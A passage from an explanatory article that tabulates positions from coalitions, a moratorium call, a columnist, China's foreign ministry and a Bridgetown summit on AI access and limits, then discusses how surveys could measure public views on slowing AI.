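| July statement by the two coalitions | Global public compute | A "South-led AI paradigm" | No limit, but bans on some uses of AI |
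| Moratorium call | Not among the five conditions | Not among the five conditions | Immediate stop |
| Kumar's column | Secondary to safety | A coalition that India would help to lead | Stricter duties as capabilities grow |
| Chinese foreign ministry | "Open and inclusive development" | Joint promotion by all parties | Rejected the American companies' approach |
| Bridgetown summit | Shared regional chips | A role for small states | Human control, without a cap |

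### What the public might want

These statements come from officials, campaigners and a newspaper columnist, whose views may differ from the public's. The organisations that called for a moratorium wrote of a growing public consensus on the need for urgent action, but their own agreement is not evidence of one. Similarly, a minister's request for data centres does not show that voters would reject a limit on frontier training.

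An opinion survey could test this only if it asked separate questions about access to AI, influence over its rules and limits on its development. A nurse in Lagos might want a cheaper medical chatbot, think Nigeria should help write the rules and also want companies to stop building more powerful models. A question about whether AI will do more good than harm would not reveal all three views.

Answers would also depend on how a question about slowing AI was worded. People might support a limit on American and Chinese companies but oppose one that took away services they already used. An online poll would leave out people without an internet connection, who have the least access to AI now and might have the most to gain or lose from slowing it down.
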